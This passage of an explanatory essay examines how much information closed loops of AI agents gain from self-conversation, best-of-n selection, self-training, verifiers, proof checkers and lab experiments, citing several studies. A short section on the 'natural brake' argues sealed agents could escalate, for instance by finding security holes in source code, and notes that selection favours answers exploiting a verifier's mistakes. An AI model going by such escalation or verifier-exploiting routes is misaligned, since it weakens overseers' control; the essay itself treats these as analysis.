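Most of these settings had only three runs per model, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. AutoGen, one of the other frameworks, raised Phi-4's within-run diversity by an estimated 0.20, more than doubling it, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. Telling the agents not to repeat themselves raised the estimate in all four models, but again not significantly. No tested change worked reliably, though the results don't rule out that some of them work.

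When Kong and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 2, the vocabulary of Microsoft's Phi-4 grew about 36-fold, but its within-run semantic diversity fell from 0.15 to 0.02. GPT-4-mini's vocabulary grew 21-fold and its diversity fell from 0.11 to 0.03. At temperature 2, the agents wrote scrambled fragments in several languages. Any ten rounds of scrambled text look much like any other ten, which probably explains the low diversity. The conversations usually moved furthest at intermediate temperatures, so the researchers don't conclude that more randomness generally reduces diversity.

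Separate runs of Phi-4 were further apart at temperature 0 (0.45), where there is no random sampling, than at temperature 2 (0.02). The agents were given different random names in each run and mentioned them to one another. Those few random characters at the start were apparently enough to send the conversations in different directions, but the resulting variation added no knowledge.

The test with unrelated text is the most relevant one for closure. Every 30 rounds, the researchers added passages on other subjects to the prompts of three GPT-4-mini agents. The passages came from outside the loop and were new to the agents. They diverted the conversation for a while, but it didn't become reliably more diverse over 200 rounds. The passages had little lasting effect because they were unrelated to the discussion and weren't saved to memory. Adding text from outside the loop is therefore not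 enough by itself to make the conversation more diverse.

Kong and colleagues suspect that the conversations narrow because the models increasingly copy from them. The agents' tendency to agree doesn't fully explain the narrowing, since steering that cut this tendency by 58% on a benchmark made no difference, and a single model talking to itself showed the same early movement and later slowdown. Inside Llama 3 8B, another small model, the researchers looked at induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and promote whatever followed it. In 61% of the cases they examined, the continuation that had been most common before was also the model's top prediction. They also found that 92% of the words that were common early on were still in use near the end, compared with 17% of the rare ones. Some of that gap would appear in any text, because rare words recur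 less often.

The study's main limitation on the question of fresh information is that its agents had no target. It measures variety, but outputs can be varied without carrying new information, as in the coin loop with the imaginary head and tail. The researchers didn't test how the collapse would be affected by useful outside information, such as search results or experimental data on a problem the agents were trying to solve. Their results also provide little support for the idea that activity slows on its own. The agents in the main experiment kept going for all 1,000 rounds and produced about 104,000 messages.

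### Agents with a task

Giving agents a task doesn't remove the problem. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss a research topic and write a proposal. For each setting, they ran 50 separate sessions on each of 20 topics and compared the finished proposals. As groups grew from three agents to seven, the Vendi score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47. Multiplying by the number of agents gives total scores of about 3.1 and 3.3, so the four extra agents added very little diversity.

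Here the personas in the prompts mattered. Groups of junior researchers with no leader had a Vendi score of 8.08, against 4.65 for groups of experts from different fields. However, DeepSeek-V3, which was both the model behind the agents and the judge, rated the experts' proposals somewhat higher. Personas didn't help in Kong's experiments, but those agents had no work to apply them to, and there were far fewer runs.

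The two studies also differ on the cause. Chen and colleagues blame the way agents interact rather than the models. Their agents started with more varied ideas when they wrote them down separately before any discussion, and criticism continued for longer when the group was split into subgroups. But they also report that GPT-5.1 agents tended to stay in the same narrow region whatever the personas and group structure, which suggests that the model also limits variety. Together with Kong's single-model result, this makes it likely that both the interaction and the model matter. Writing separately would then work by keeping agents from copying each other and losing the variety the model already has, but it can't add facts the model doesn't know.

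### How selection turns guesses into information

The random guesses at the lock become useful once somebody tries them. A guess that opens the lock provides all 10 bits of the code, while a failed guess rules out one of the thousand combinations. On average, the first try provides about 0.01 bits. All the information comes from the lock, and trying 000, 001, 002 and so on would have worked just as well as guessing randomly.

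With language models, the usual version of this is best-of-n sampling, where the model writes n answers and a judge keeps the best one. To calculate how much this changes the output, we give each possible answer a position u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's answers that the judge considers worse. A single answer is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale, but the best of n has probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1.

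The standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. In this case the ratio is n·uⁿ⁻¹. Since ln u averages −1/n for the best of n answers, the divergence is

ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 64, that is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats. A nat is the natural-logarithm unit of information and equals 1.44 bits, so this is about 4.6 bits. Choosing from 2 answers gives 0.28 bits, and choosing from 1,024 gives 8.6 bits. When n is large, doubling it adds only about one bit.

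This figure also limits how much the chosen answer can reveal about a target that only the judge can see. The mutual information between the judge's standard and the chosen answer is the average divergence between the answer's distribution under each standard and its distribution averaged over all the standards the judge might have had. That can't be more than the average divergence from the original model's output distribution. So a loop that receives only the best of 64 answers gets at most 4.6 bits about the target from that choice. It could get more if it also kept the rejected answers and the judge's marks, since 64 pass-or-fail marks can carry up to 64 bits.

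Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely answers, selection can't shift its output by more than 1 bit, even with a million samples. The formula is nearly exact when the same answer is unlikely to come up twice. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the error for n = 64 is less than 0.01 nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) contains a related analysis of the bound.

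So random sampling is useful in a loop that has an outside judge, such as a person, a compiler or a proof checker, because it produces different answers for the judge to choose between. A conversation that has collapsed semantically gives the judge fewer distinct answers.

If the model judges its own output, selection can still shift that output by up to 4.6 bits, but none of them come from outside the loop, because the standard the model judges by is already part of the loop's state. The output may still improve. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) call this sharpening in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, and explain that a model is often better at recognizing a good answer than at producing one. In their simplest version, the judge is the probability the model assigns to the complete answer.

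Suppose a model starts its answer with word A 60% of the time and word B 40% of the time. After A there are ten equally likely continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. After B there is only one, so that answer has a probability of 40%. A model that always picks the most probable next word starts with A and produces one of the 6% answers. If it instead samples 50 complete answers and keeps the most probable, it almost certainly finds the 40% one. Huang and colleagues tried this with seven models on six tasks, and it often improved accuracy. They also showed how to train a model on its own best answers, so that it gives them without 50 attempts.

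Sharpening works only when a model is better at judging answers than at producing them. *Mind the Gap* (2024) defines a generation-verification gap, which is roughly how much the average quality rises when the model uses its own evaluations to select among its answers. A model that already gets 99% of a task right can gain at most one percentage point. If the model confidently prefers a wrong answer, sharpening makes that answer more common.

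Zenil and colleagues compared self-training with outside verification on the task of finding the hidden mechanism that had generated some data. The loop that trained on its own output remained consistent with itself but got no better at matching the mechanism. Another loop, which chose its own queries and had an independent verifier check its proposals, found the correct mechanism in every run, after about five cycles on average.

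The verifier doesn't have to be designed for the purpose. For example, if a group of agents sends random commands to a server and keeps the ones the server accepts, the server acts as the verifier. Its responses add information about the server that the random commands lacked, so the agents can learn which commands work without human involvement.

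## Does running code or checking a proof add new information?

A server's reply to a command depends on facts about that server. A program that only does arithmetic is a harder case, because its output follows entirely from its code and input. A loop that has both already has, in principle, everything the run will print. In Shannon's theory, which all the calculations in bits so far have used, such a run adds no information, because for any fixed function f, the entropy of f(X) can't exceed the entropy of X. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object, leads to almost the same conclusion. Applying a function to the object can increase its complexity by at most the length of the function's code, plus a constant.

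AlphaZero, a game-playing program, started with the rules of chess and no human games, and played against itself until it was better than any human. The rules and the learning algorithm are short, but the trained network holds megabytes of knowledge about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses AlphaZero as one of its main puzzles, since both theories seem to imply that the program learned next to nothing.

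The definition of closure has the same problem. The rules of chess determine the best move in a position, so if that move is the target, it can't differ between two worlds in which the loop has the same state. A self-play loop that keeps the rules in its state is therefore closed with respect to good chess, but it still gets better at chess. Zenil and colleagues prefer to say that self-play isn't closed in the relevant sense, because the rules and the win condition stay fixed whatever the player does. The difference is mostly in how the rules are classified, since Zenil and colleagues treat them as outside the player, while the equation includes them in the loop's state.

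### Learning without new data

According to Finzi and colleagues, the puzzle arises because the classical theories assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer would know perfect play just from knowing the rules of chess, while anyone else would need thousands of hours of computing to get from the rules to perfect play.

An example from Zenil and colleagues puts this into numbers. Picture a file with 1,000 lines and a mark on one of them, where the target is the number of the marked line. That number is worth about 10 bits, and since the file is part of the loop's state, the loop formally has all of them from the start. But a loop that has read only the first b of n lines has either found the mark or merely ruled out those b lines. On average it has

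log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b)

bits, which comes to 5.5 bits after 500 lines. A loop that tries 500 combinations on the three-digit lock also gets 5.5 bits. From the inside the two searches look alike, but the lock's bits are outside information and the file's are computed information. With enough time, the loop could have found the marked line without any contact with the world, which no amount of thinking would do for the lock.

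Computed information reduces the uncertainty of a reasoner with limited time but would add nothing for one with unlimited time. The data processing inequality still sets an upper limit on information, but most loops are far below it.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues wanted a measure of how much a limited observer can learn from a given set of data. They consider all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T, and choose the program P that minimizes

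(length of P in bits) + (average of log₂ 1/P(X)).

The second term is the number of bits needed to write down the data X with the program's help. For the program that minimizes the sum of the two terms, the program's length is the *epiplexity* of the data, and the second term is the data's *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity measures the pattern worth learning in the time available, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random afterwards.

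Some computations produce only random information. A cryptographic random number generator can stretch a secret seed of 128 bits into a million bits. The Shannon entropy of the result is at most 128 bits, because the seed determines everything. If secure generators exist, as cryptographers believe, nobody without the seed can tell the output from coin tosses in any practical amount of time, so its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and its epiplexity is close to zero. A loop that trained on this output would learn almost nothing from it.

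Other computations produce patterns. Finzi and colleagues showed this with cellular automata, rows of cells that are either on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its present value and those of its two neighbors. They started rows of 64 cells at random, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. With rule 15, the models soon predicted perfectly, so there was little to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress. With rule 54, their predictions kept improving as the researchers used more compute for training, which is the sign of high epiplexity. The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run. So running code can create something to learn, but a particular piece of code may not.

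Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the training of neural networks. The faster method uses the loss curve, which shows how many bits of surprise each new piece of data causes during training, and takes the area between this curve and its final level. If the loss falls in a straight line from 8 bits per token to 2 over a million tokens and then stays flat, the area is 3 million bits, or 375 kilobytes. This works as a rough guide but isn't rigorous. The more careful method, typically two to ten times slower, trains a second network, the student, on text written by the first, and adds up how far the student's predictions are from its teacher's at every step. The faster method usually gives estimates several times larger, though both tend to rank datasets in the same order. *Compositional Objectives*, a 2026 follow-up, needs a signal that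 takes little compute for each batch of data and that a network could train on directly, and notes that neither method provides one.

Epiplexity explains how a loop can learn from its own computation without breaking any theorem. It doesn't show that the loop is learning anything relevant, because its definition contains no target. Finzi and colleagues stress that it doesn't guarantee success at a particular task. An agent that spends a week studying rule 54 absorbs a lot of structure but gets no closer to fixing the shop's delivery dates. The theoretical results on large amounts of structure are also still limited. Finzi and colleagues have proved that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the size of the data, which is very slow. The evidence for larger amounts comes from measurements.

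### Two things that a code run returns

When an agent runs code, the output usually mixes logical consequences of the code with facts about the machine. For example, a program might sort a list and print how long the sort took. The sorted list is computed information, because any computer that works properly would produce the same one. The running time depends on the processor and on what else the machine is doing, so it is outside information. Library versions, file contents, the clock time, and the amount of free memory are also outside information.

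A practical way to identify outside information in a program's output is to imagine running the same program on another machine that also works correctly. Anything that could come out differently there is outside information. By this test, even simple arithmetic can provide some. In Python 2, 7/2 gives 3, and in Python 3 it gives 3.5, so an agent that sees 3.5 has learned that it is running Python 3.

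Tests are also a mixed case. If an agent writes its own tests for a program, the results follow entirely from code it already has. If a customer wrote the tests and the agent can't read them, each result also depends on what the customer wants, so running them brings information about that into the loop. Simulations work like the agent's own tests. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), a paper on physics, describes running a simulator as making structure that was implicit in the program accessible to a learner. The run gives no evidence that nature follows the simulator's equations.

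### What a pass or a fail is worth

A compiler, test suite or proof checker often returns only a verdict. If an attempt passes with probability p, the verdict is worth −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average:

| Chance of passing | Average bits per verdict |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.72 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 |

At a pass rate of 1%, each pass provides 6.6 bits of information and each failure only about 0.01 bits. A thousand attempts provide at most 81 bits. An error message that names the faulty line can provide much more than a bare "fail".

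When a verdict is about logic, the bits it provides measure the loop's uncertainty. A reasoner with unlimited time would already know whether a proof is valid, so it would learn nothing from the verdict. The verdict is useful only because the loop couldn't easily have computed it without the checker.

The table also shows why problems should be of the right difficulty. If a model solves every problem, or none, the verdicts carry zero bits of information. This is a real danger for a loop that sets its own problems, and Absolute Zero is designed to avoid it.

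### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one language model invent programming puzzles and solve them. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and an output, with one part missing. The model might have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. Python runs the program to check the answer, and training then strengthens whatever led to correct solutions. The only example the researchers provided was a program that returns its input unchanged.

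The model also gets a reward for inventing good puzzles, equal to the share of attempts that fail, or zero if they all fail. Nearly impossible puzzles therefore usually earn nothing. If each of n attempts has a chance r of solving the puzzle, the expected reward is (1 − r) − (1 − r)ⁿ. With eight attempts, this is highest at a success rate of about 26%, where each verdict provides 0.8 bits of information.

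Almost everything that Python returned was computed information. Zhao and colleagues banned packages that give access to the system, ran every program twice, and threw out those that gave two different answers. (Repetition doesn't filter out facts that stay the same between runs, such as the version of Python, but these make little difference to the puzzles.)

The loop still improved Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model with 7 billion parameters. Its average score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on programming benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics benchmarks, although none of the training puzzles came from mathematics collections. Larger models gained more, with average gains across the two subjects of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

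"Zero data" refers only to this stage of training. The model had already been trained on an enormous amount of human text and code, and some of the gain probably comes from learning to use that material. One comparison supports this. Absolute Zero raised the plain version of Qwen2.5-7B from 39.8 to about 46.8, while Qwen's own instruction-tuned version, which never went through the loop, scores 46.7. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) tested the released Absolute Zero models on five sets of problems. The one built on the plain version scored below the instruction-tuned model on four of them, with 32.8% against 49.7% on the hardest mathematics problems. They caution that this isn't a controlled comparison, since the two models had different kinds of training.

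### Amplifying and compounding

Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, looked for a setting that could show whether the model learned something new or only got more reliable at what it could already do. A loop *amplifies* if it more often produces solutions that the original model would have found with enough attempts. It *compounds* if its gains speed up from round to round, or if it reaches solutions that the original model wouldn't have found even with many attempts.

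In each problem, the model sees two examples of how a piece of text changes, such as a full name turning into initials, and has to write a small program that makes the same change to texts it hasn't seen. An exact interpreter checks the program. It is easy to generate such problems by running secret random programs, as Strozzi did, but hard to work out a program from the examples. In each round, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 attempted new problems, and the next version trained only on the correct programs. No stronger model was involved.

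The measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. After two rounds of self-training, the results were as follows:

| | Starting model | After self-training |
|---|---|---|
| Easier problems, 8 attempts | 46.0% | 53.0% |
| Easier problems, 64 attempts | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Harder problems, 8 attempts | 38.0% | 46.0% |
| Harder problems, 64 attempts | 57.5% | 52.5% |

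The trained model does better than the starting model with 8 attempts but worse with 64. Strozzi repeated the training four times, and the starting model did better at 64 attempts every time.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the starting model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 4%. Most of its verified solutions are to A, so after training on them, it solves A in 50% of attempts and B in only 1%. With 8 attempts per problem, the average chance of solving a problem at least once rises from 42% to 54%. With 64 attempts, the starting model would very likely have solved both, and the average drops from 96% to 74%.

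The gains also shrank in the second round. Averaged over the four repetitions, the score with 8 attempts rose by 7.2 points and then 1.9 on the easier problems, and by 5.1 and then 2.8 on the harder ones. This is amplification by Strozzi's definition, and we should expect it from this kind of loop. The interpreter can only confirm programs that the model has written, so a correct program that the model never writes can't enter the training data.

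I would not generalize far from two rounds with one small model, and Strozzi doesn't either. Strozzi also discusses a counterexample, ProRL, in which other researchers continued reinforcement learning for thousands of steps on a wide range of tasks. Their model solved some problems that the original had failed at every number of attempts tested. Zero successes can mean too few attempts, and the apparent zeros in Strozzi's own data disappeared with larger samples. But ProRL ran longer and had more ways to explore, so Strozzi's result may describe a short loop with a verifier that only confirms answers better than self-training in general.

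### More thinking or more evidence

Zenil and colleagues ran two experiments, both on the same kind of task, that separate computed information from outside information unusually well. They chose 48 of 11,250 short rules as the hidden mechanisms. Each rule generates a sequence of zeros and ones.

In the first experiment, the evidence stayed fixed at 16 digits and only the amount of searching changed. A predictor that considered longer and longer candidate rules, and averaged the predictions of those that fit, got 74.8% of the next 64 digits right, compared with 50% for guessing and 54.4% for a small neural network trained on the same 16 digits. The extra accuracy is computed information, though the researchers helped by making sure the right rule was among the candidates.

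The second experiment, mentioned earlier, compares self-training with outside verification. Three loops each started with 8 real digits and ran for 14 rounds. One loop added its own predictions to the evidence. The other two received a true digit every round, one at a random position and the other at the position where the best candidates disagreed most.

| Source of the new digit | Accuracy at the end | Exact rule found | Agreement with accepted evidence |
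|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own prediction | 53.8% | 2.1% | 100% |
| A true digit, random position | 99.0% | 87.5% | 100% |
| A true digit, chosen position | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column shows that monitoring a loop by its consistency can be misleading. Picking one rule out of 11,250 takes 13.5 bits, and the first 8 digits supply at most 8 of them. The remaining 5.5 bits are about what 5 well-chosen digits can provide, which fits the roughly five rounds needed by the loop that chose its positions.

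Zenil and colleagues call the source of the true digits a verifier, but it does more than a compiler or proof checker because it reveals facts about a sequence that the loop could not have derived from its 8 digits. The experiment therefore provides strong evidence for the value of outside information, but little evidence about what a loop can gain from checking its own logic.

### When the model is its own verifier

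Qi and colleagues studied the second issue with knights and knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is who. Every puzzle contains everything needed to solve it. An answer key therefore gives a perfect reasoner zero bits of new information, and any benefit to a model must be computed information.

In one experiment, a model wrote several answers to each puzzle, judged them itself, and was then trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. A comparison run used an exact answer key instead of the model's verdicts. Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters scored 31.0% before training. Training on its own verdicts, first with easy puzzles and then with harder ones, raised its score to 44.8%, while training with the answer key raised it to 53.3%. The model's own verdicts therefore produced more than half of the gain that the answer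 key did.

The results depend heavily on model size. The version with 12 billion parameters started at 47.5% and reached 52.8% when it criticized and revised its answers, nearly as high as the 53.6% it reached with the answer key. But it used the key for only one round. In the smaller model, a second round with the key had added almost 7 points, so the true gap between the two methods at 12 billion parameters is probably larger. The smallest version, with 1 billion parameters, rose from 7.8% to 8.4% at best, and with most settings, judging its own answers made it worse.

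As in Strozzi's experiment, self-judged training improved reliability, raising the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt but hardly changing the share solved within 32 attempts. The 4-billion-parameter model gained only one to three points on ordinary mathematics problems, where plausible but wrong arguments are harder to spot.

### What a verifier's mistakes do

A verifier can reject right answers, which mostly wastes effort, or accept wrong ones, which is worse because the loop then trains or builds on them. This harm is greatest where the model is weak.

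A verifier might accept 99% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If half of the model's answers are right, 95% of the accepted ones will be right. If only 1% are right, the verifier will accept five wrong answers for every right one. Each verdict then provides an average of 0.04 bits of information, half as much as a perfect verdict would. If a loop moves to harder problems so that the model can learn more, the same verifier will give a less reliable signal.

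Asking the verifier several times helps if its mistakes are random. Qi and colleagues did this and kept an answer only if a large enough majority of the verdicts agreed, which made the labels more accurate. But more votes can't remove a mistake that the verifier makes every time. Selection then favors answers that exploit the mistake, since they always pass.

A checker's error rate on random mistakes is a poor guide to its error rate in a loop that writes answers to pass the check. In Strozzi's data, the interpreter never misjudged what it ran, but during an attempt it could test a program only on the two visible examples. Strozzi found that a random wrong program passes such a test 0.5% of the time, but the model wrote its programs to fit those two examples. With eight attempts, it found a program that passed for 59.4% of the easier problems. When Strozzi simply took one that passed, it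 was right for only 34.1% of the easier problems, so about four in ten of the chosen programs were wrong. A second model, trained to guess which of the passing programs would work on unseen texts, raised the share of correct choices by 9.1 points.

### A proof with no measurements in it

Verifiers come closest to perfect in mathematics. Lean, a proof assistant introduced in 2013, checks every step of a proof written in its language. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), mathematicians before Lean had to check and recheck their work by hand, and a tiny error could invalidate the whole proof.

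In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as a four-page note and the Lean code, with no conventional paper.

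A proof checker can accept a proof that doesn't establish the intended theorem. The formal statement might not mean what people think it means, the code might depend on an unproved assumption, or the checker might have a bug. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) addresses all three problems. Experts had vetted the formal statement, two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly this statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) compiled all 175,187 files and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results the theorems rely on.

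In Shannon's terms, the proof added no information, because the truth of the hypothesis already followed from the axioms and nobody had to observe the world to settle it. But people had been trying to compute that one bit for 167 years. The proof shows that a process can make great progress without receiving any measurements.

The proof doesn't show that a sealed loop could have produced it alone. Alpöge guided the work, and Claude had learned from human writing. The proof also uses published results, which Rubinstein is compiling into a list. People chose the target too. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, a 2025 report, describes adding a formal statement of the hypothesis to Lean's library well before there was a proof. Most of these contributions were also computed information, which mathematicians had worked out earlier. A loop with enough computing power could in principle rediscover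 them, but no experiment so far has measured how much computing that would take.

Checking a proof also doesn't make it easier to understand. The second version of Rubinstein's explanation for human readers ran to 265 pages and still relied on 13 hypotheses that are proved in the Lean code but not in the text. A loop can therefore produce a correct proof and verify it long before the people watching can understand it.

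### How much of the natural brake is left

Some closed loops learn nothing but still avoid degenerating. A loop is a stronger exception to the first premise of the natural brake argument if it has a reliable checker and its target follows from rules it already has. Such a loop can improve while still meeting the definition of closed, as AlphaZero did, and the data processing inequality gives no reason for it to stop improving before it has worked out everything the rules imply.

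This applies to more than games and theorems. Agents on a computer with no network connection could write faster algorithms. If they had a program's source code, they could also search it for security holes, because the code determines whether a hole exists. If their escalation depended on skills like these, a lack of fresh data from the world wouldn't stop it.

Gains leveled off in the small experiments, but that is weak evidence for even a milder version of the brake. Strozzi's model and Qi's models leveled off above where they started, and neither experiment suggests that a loop becomes less active on a plateau. The gains were limited by what the models could already reach and judge. Qi's larger models could judge better, so this limit weakens as models improve and isn't much of a safeguard.

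Sealed agents are limited mainly by their ignorance of particular facts. They could find a security hole in their copy of a program, but they couldn't work out by computation alone whether a given company still runs that version.

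## What do experiments and real environments add that code cannot?

To find out whether a company still runs the old version, the agents would have to contact its server and see how it responds. Either response is compatible with everything in the agents' files, so the response is outside information. Any experiment works the same way, because its result depends on the thing being tested. A stone's weight, for example, doesn't depend on what a model believes about it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, also notes that physical measurements don't depend on an agent's confidence, prose or training data.

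An experiment is worth the loop's uncertainty about the result, minus the part of that uncertainty that is only noise:

I(X;S | Z) = H(S | Z) − H(S | X, Z).

The information an experiment adds is the average amount by which its result reduces the loop's uncertainty about the target. Suppose an agent gives even odds on whether a powder dissolves in water. A perfect test provides 1 bit. A test that misreads one sample in ten loses 0.47 bits to noise and provides 0.53. If the powder turns the water cloudy whether or not it dissolves, watching for cloudiness provides no information, even though the experiment is real.

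A result also doesn't test the agent's explanation for it. The agent may think the powder dissolved because it was finely ground. If the real reason is the water's temperature, the agent can keep predicting correctly until the water is cold.

### From board games to the physical world

Agents practice mostly in artificial environments because the real world is often too expensive, dangerous or private (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026). *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, their survey, defines an environment as a system with a hidden state that the agent's actions change and its observations partly reveal. What an agent can learn from an environment depends on where the facts in that hidden state come from.

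Suppose the target is how long a delivery van takes to get from its depot to the hospital on a Monday morning. A board game about deliveries won't help. An agent that has the rulebook can learn to play well, but what it learns is computed information, as in AlphaZero's case. The dice rolls and card orders are new each time, but they are unrelated to the town.

A hand-written traffic simulator can give an agent facts it lacked, such as the street map, the speed limits and the timing of the lights, because its programmer entered them. But if a bridge closed last week and the programmer doesn't know, simulated vans will keep crossing it. If the agent wrote the simulator itself, it learns only the consequences of its own assumptions.

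A neural network trained on a year of GPS records can reproduce habits that no programmer thought of, such as drivers avoiding the street by the school at eight o'clock. But by the data processing inequality, its output can't contain more information about the town than its training data and design did, so it can't provide news of the bridge any more than the hand-written program can. Its mistakes can also be harder to notice, since a program often stops with an error when a street is missing from its map, while a network gives a plausible travel time anyway. If one language model plays both the driver and the town, the loop gets no information from outside the model. Li, Jin and colleagues note that methods for checking whether an environment works correctly are well established, but that few people have studied fidelity, which is how closely the environment matches reality.

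Measurements can keep a simulator supplied with new information from outside the loop. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) reports that a laboratory system Google is developing continuously updates a model of its workbench, including the robot arm's position, the liquid in each container and the supply of pipette tips. The system checks every plan against this model before the robot moves.

Live software goes further than any of these simulators in one respect, because the agent is using the real system. An agent that uses the delivery company's booking system can discover its undocumented limits and how it behaves when hundreds of customers log in at once. The agent can also see that the system lists a parcel as delivered, but it can't learn from the system whether the parcel is at the hospital.

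Only a real trip is exposed to everything that affects the van, but the agent still learns only what its instruments record. A stopwatch gives the travel time but doesn't show that the driver ran a red light. An environment's realism matters less than whether it contains what the loop is trying to learn. For a loop meant to improve at chess, the chess program is the most useful of these environments and the van is useless.

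### The case for learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from experience. They grant that human data gave language models a very wide range of skills, but argue that progress from human data alone is slowing, according to a summary in TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025). They also want the rewards used to train agents to come from the consequences of the agents' actions. If a person grades a plan before anyone tries it, the system can't learn that the plan was better than the person thought.

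The central claim follows from the definition of outside information. Human writing holds an enormous number of facts, but a fact that is neither recorded nor implied by recorded facts can only come from the world. The objections concern how far and how soon experience can replace human writing.

The best successes come from fields where experience takes almost no time or money to gain. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that in mathematics and program search, a computer can check candidates almost as soon as a method generates them. In biomedicine, each test is slow, costly and only partly informative, so trying millions of candidates isn't an option.

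Simulated practice avoids the cost of real-world trials, but the agent is again limited to what the simulator includes. An agent that spends a million hours in the traffic program learns how the program behaves, even where that differs from real traffic.

There is also a practical objection. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that automated laboratories existed before language models began to direct them, and that they depend on robots, instruments and databases that a better model doesn't replace. I think these objections are right about the pace but don't refute the central claim. They also suggest that human knowledge will stay important, because an agent that can run only a few experiments needs to know which are worth trying.

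### Thirty thousand recipes for a protein

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The task was to lower the cost of making a protein in a mixture of cell extract, a DNA template, nutrients and other chemicals, rather than in living cells. The protein glows green, so an instrument can measure how much of it each mixture produces.

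GPT-5 designed plates with 78 different recipes each, and the laboratory tested every recipe in four separate wells. The measured yields went back to GPT-5, which wrote notes on them and designed the next batch. Staff mostly prepared, loaded and unloaded materials. The work took six months and went through six rounds:

| Round | Recipes | What was new | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,502 | Nothing beyond the model's own knowledge | Starting point |
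| 1 | 1,656 | Results from round 0 | Lower cost, similar yield |
| 2 | 3,586 | More results, some extra ingredients GPT-5 had suggested | Lower cost, higher yield |
| 3 | 3,211 | More results and ingredients, better DNA template and cell extract, internet access, analysis tools, a paper on the best earlier recipe | Large improvement in both |
| 4 | 4,244 | More results | Lower cost, higher yield |
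| 5 | 7,809 | More results, a new scoring method | Similar cost, much higher yield |

(The rounds add up to 28,008 recipes, slightly below the paper's total of 29,527 on 480 plates. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* gives more than 36,000 on 580 plates.)

The cheapest recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the $698 that Smith and colleagues calculated from the best earlier publication, and its yield was 27% higher. It is hard to say how much of this came from the experiments. Before round 3, people improved the biological materials and gave GPT-5 access to the internet and the earlier recipe, so that round's large improvement has several possible causes. Rounds 1 and 4 are better evidence, since little changed except the data. In a clean test, a second copy of GPT-5 would design the same number of plates without seeing any results.

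The project does show how much noise matters. In round 0, GPT-5 noted that wells with the same recipe differed by more than 40%. Averaging four such wells leaves an error of about 20%, which would hide most improvements. Staff then changed some of the stock solutions so the robots could dispense them more precisely, and the typical variation dropped to 17%. That reduced the error of a four-well average to about 8.5%, so each later plate provided more information.

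Before it had the earlier paper, GPT-5 suggested several of the ingredients that the paper's cheaper recipe depended on, including ribose and potassium phosphate. If each of 20 ingredients can have five concentrations, there are about 95 trillion possible recipes, so 30,000 blind attempts would have been nearly hopeless. GPT-5's existing knowledge from human writing narrowed the search, and the laboratory measured yields that it couldn't have known.

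Those yields depended on the container. The $422 recipe produced 3.04 grams per liter in small tubes but only 0.29 in the tiny wells where the robots did most of the screening. A $430 recipe matched it in the tubes but produced 0.72 in the wells. Smith and colleagues think yields differ between containers because different amounts of oxygen reach the mixture.

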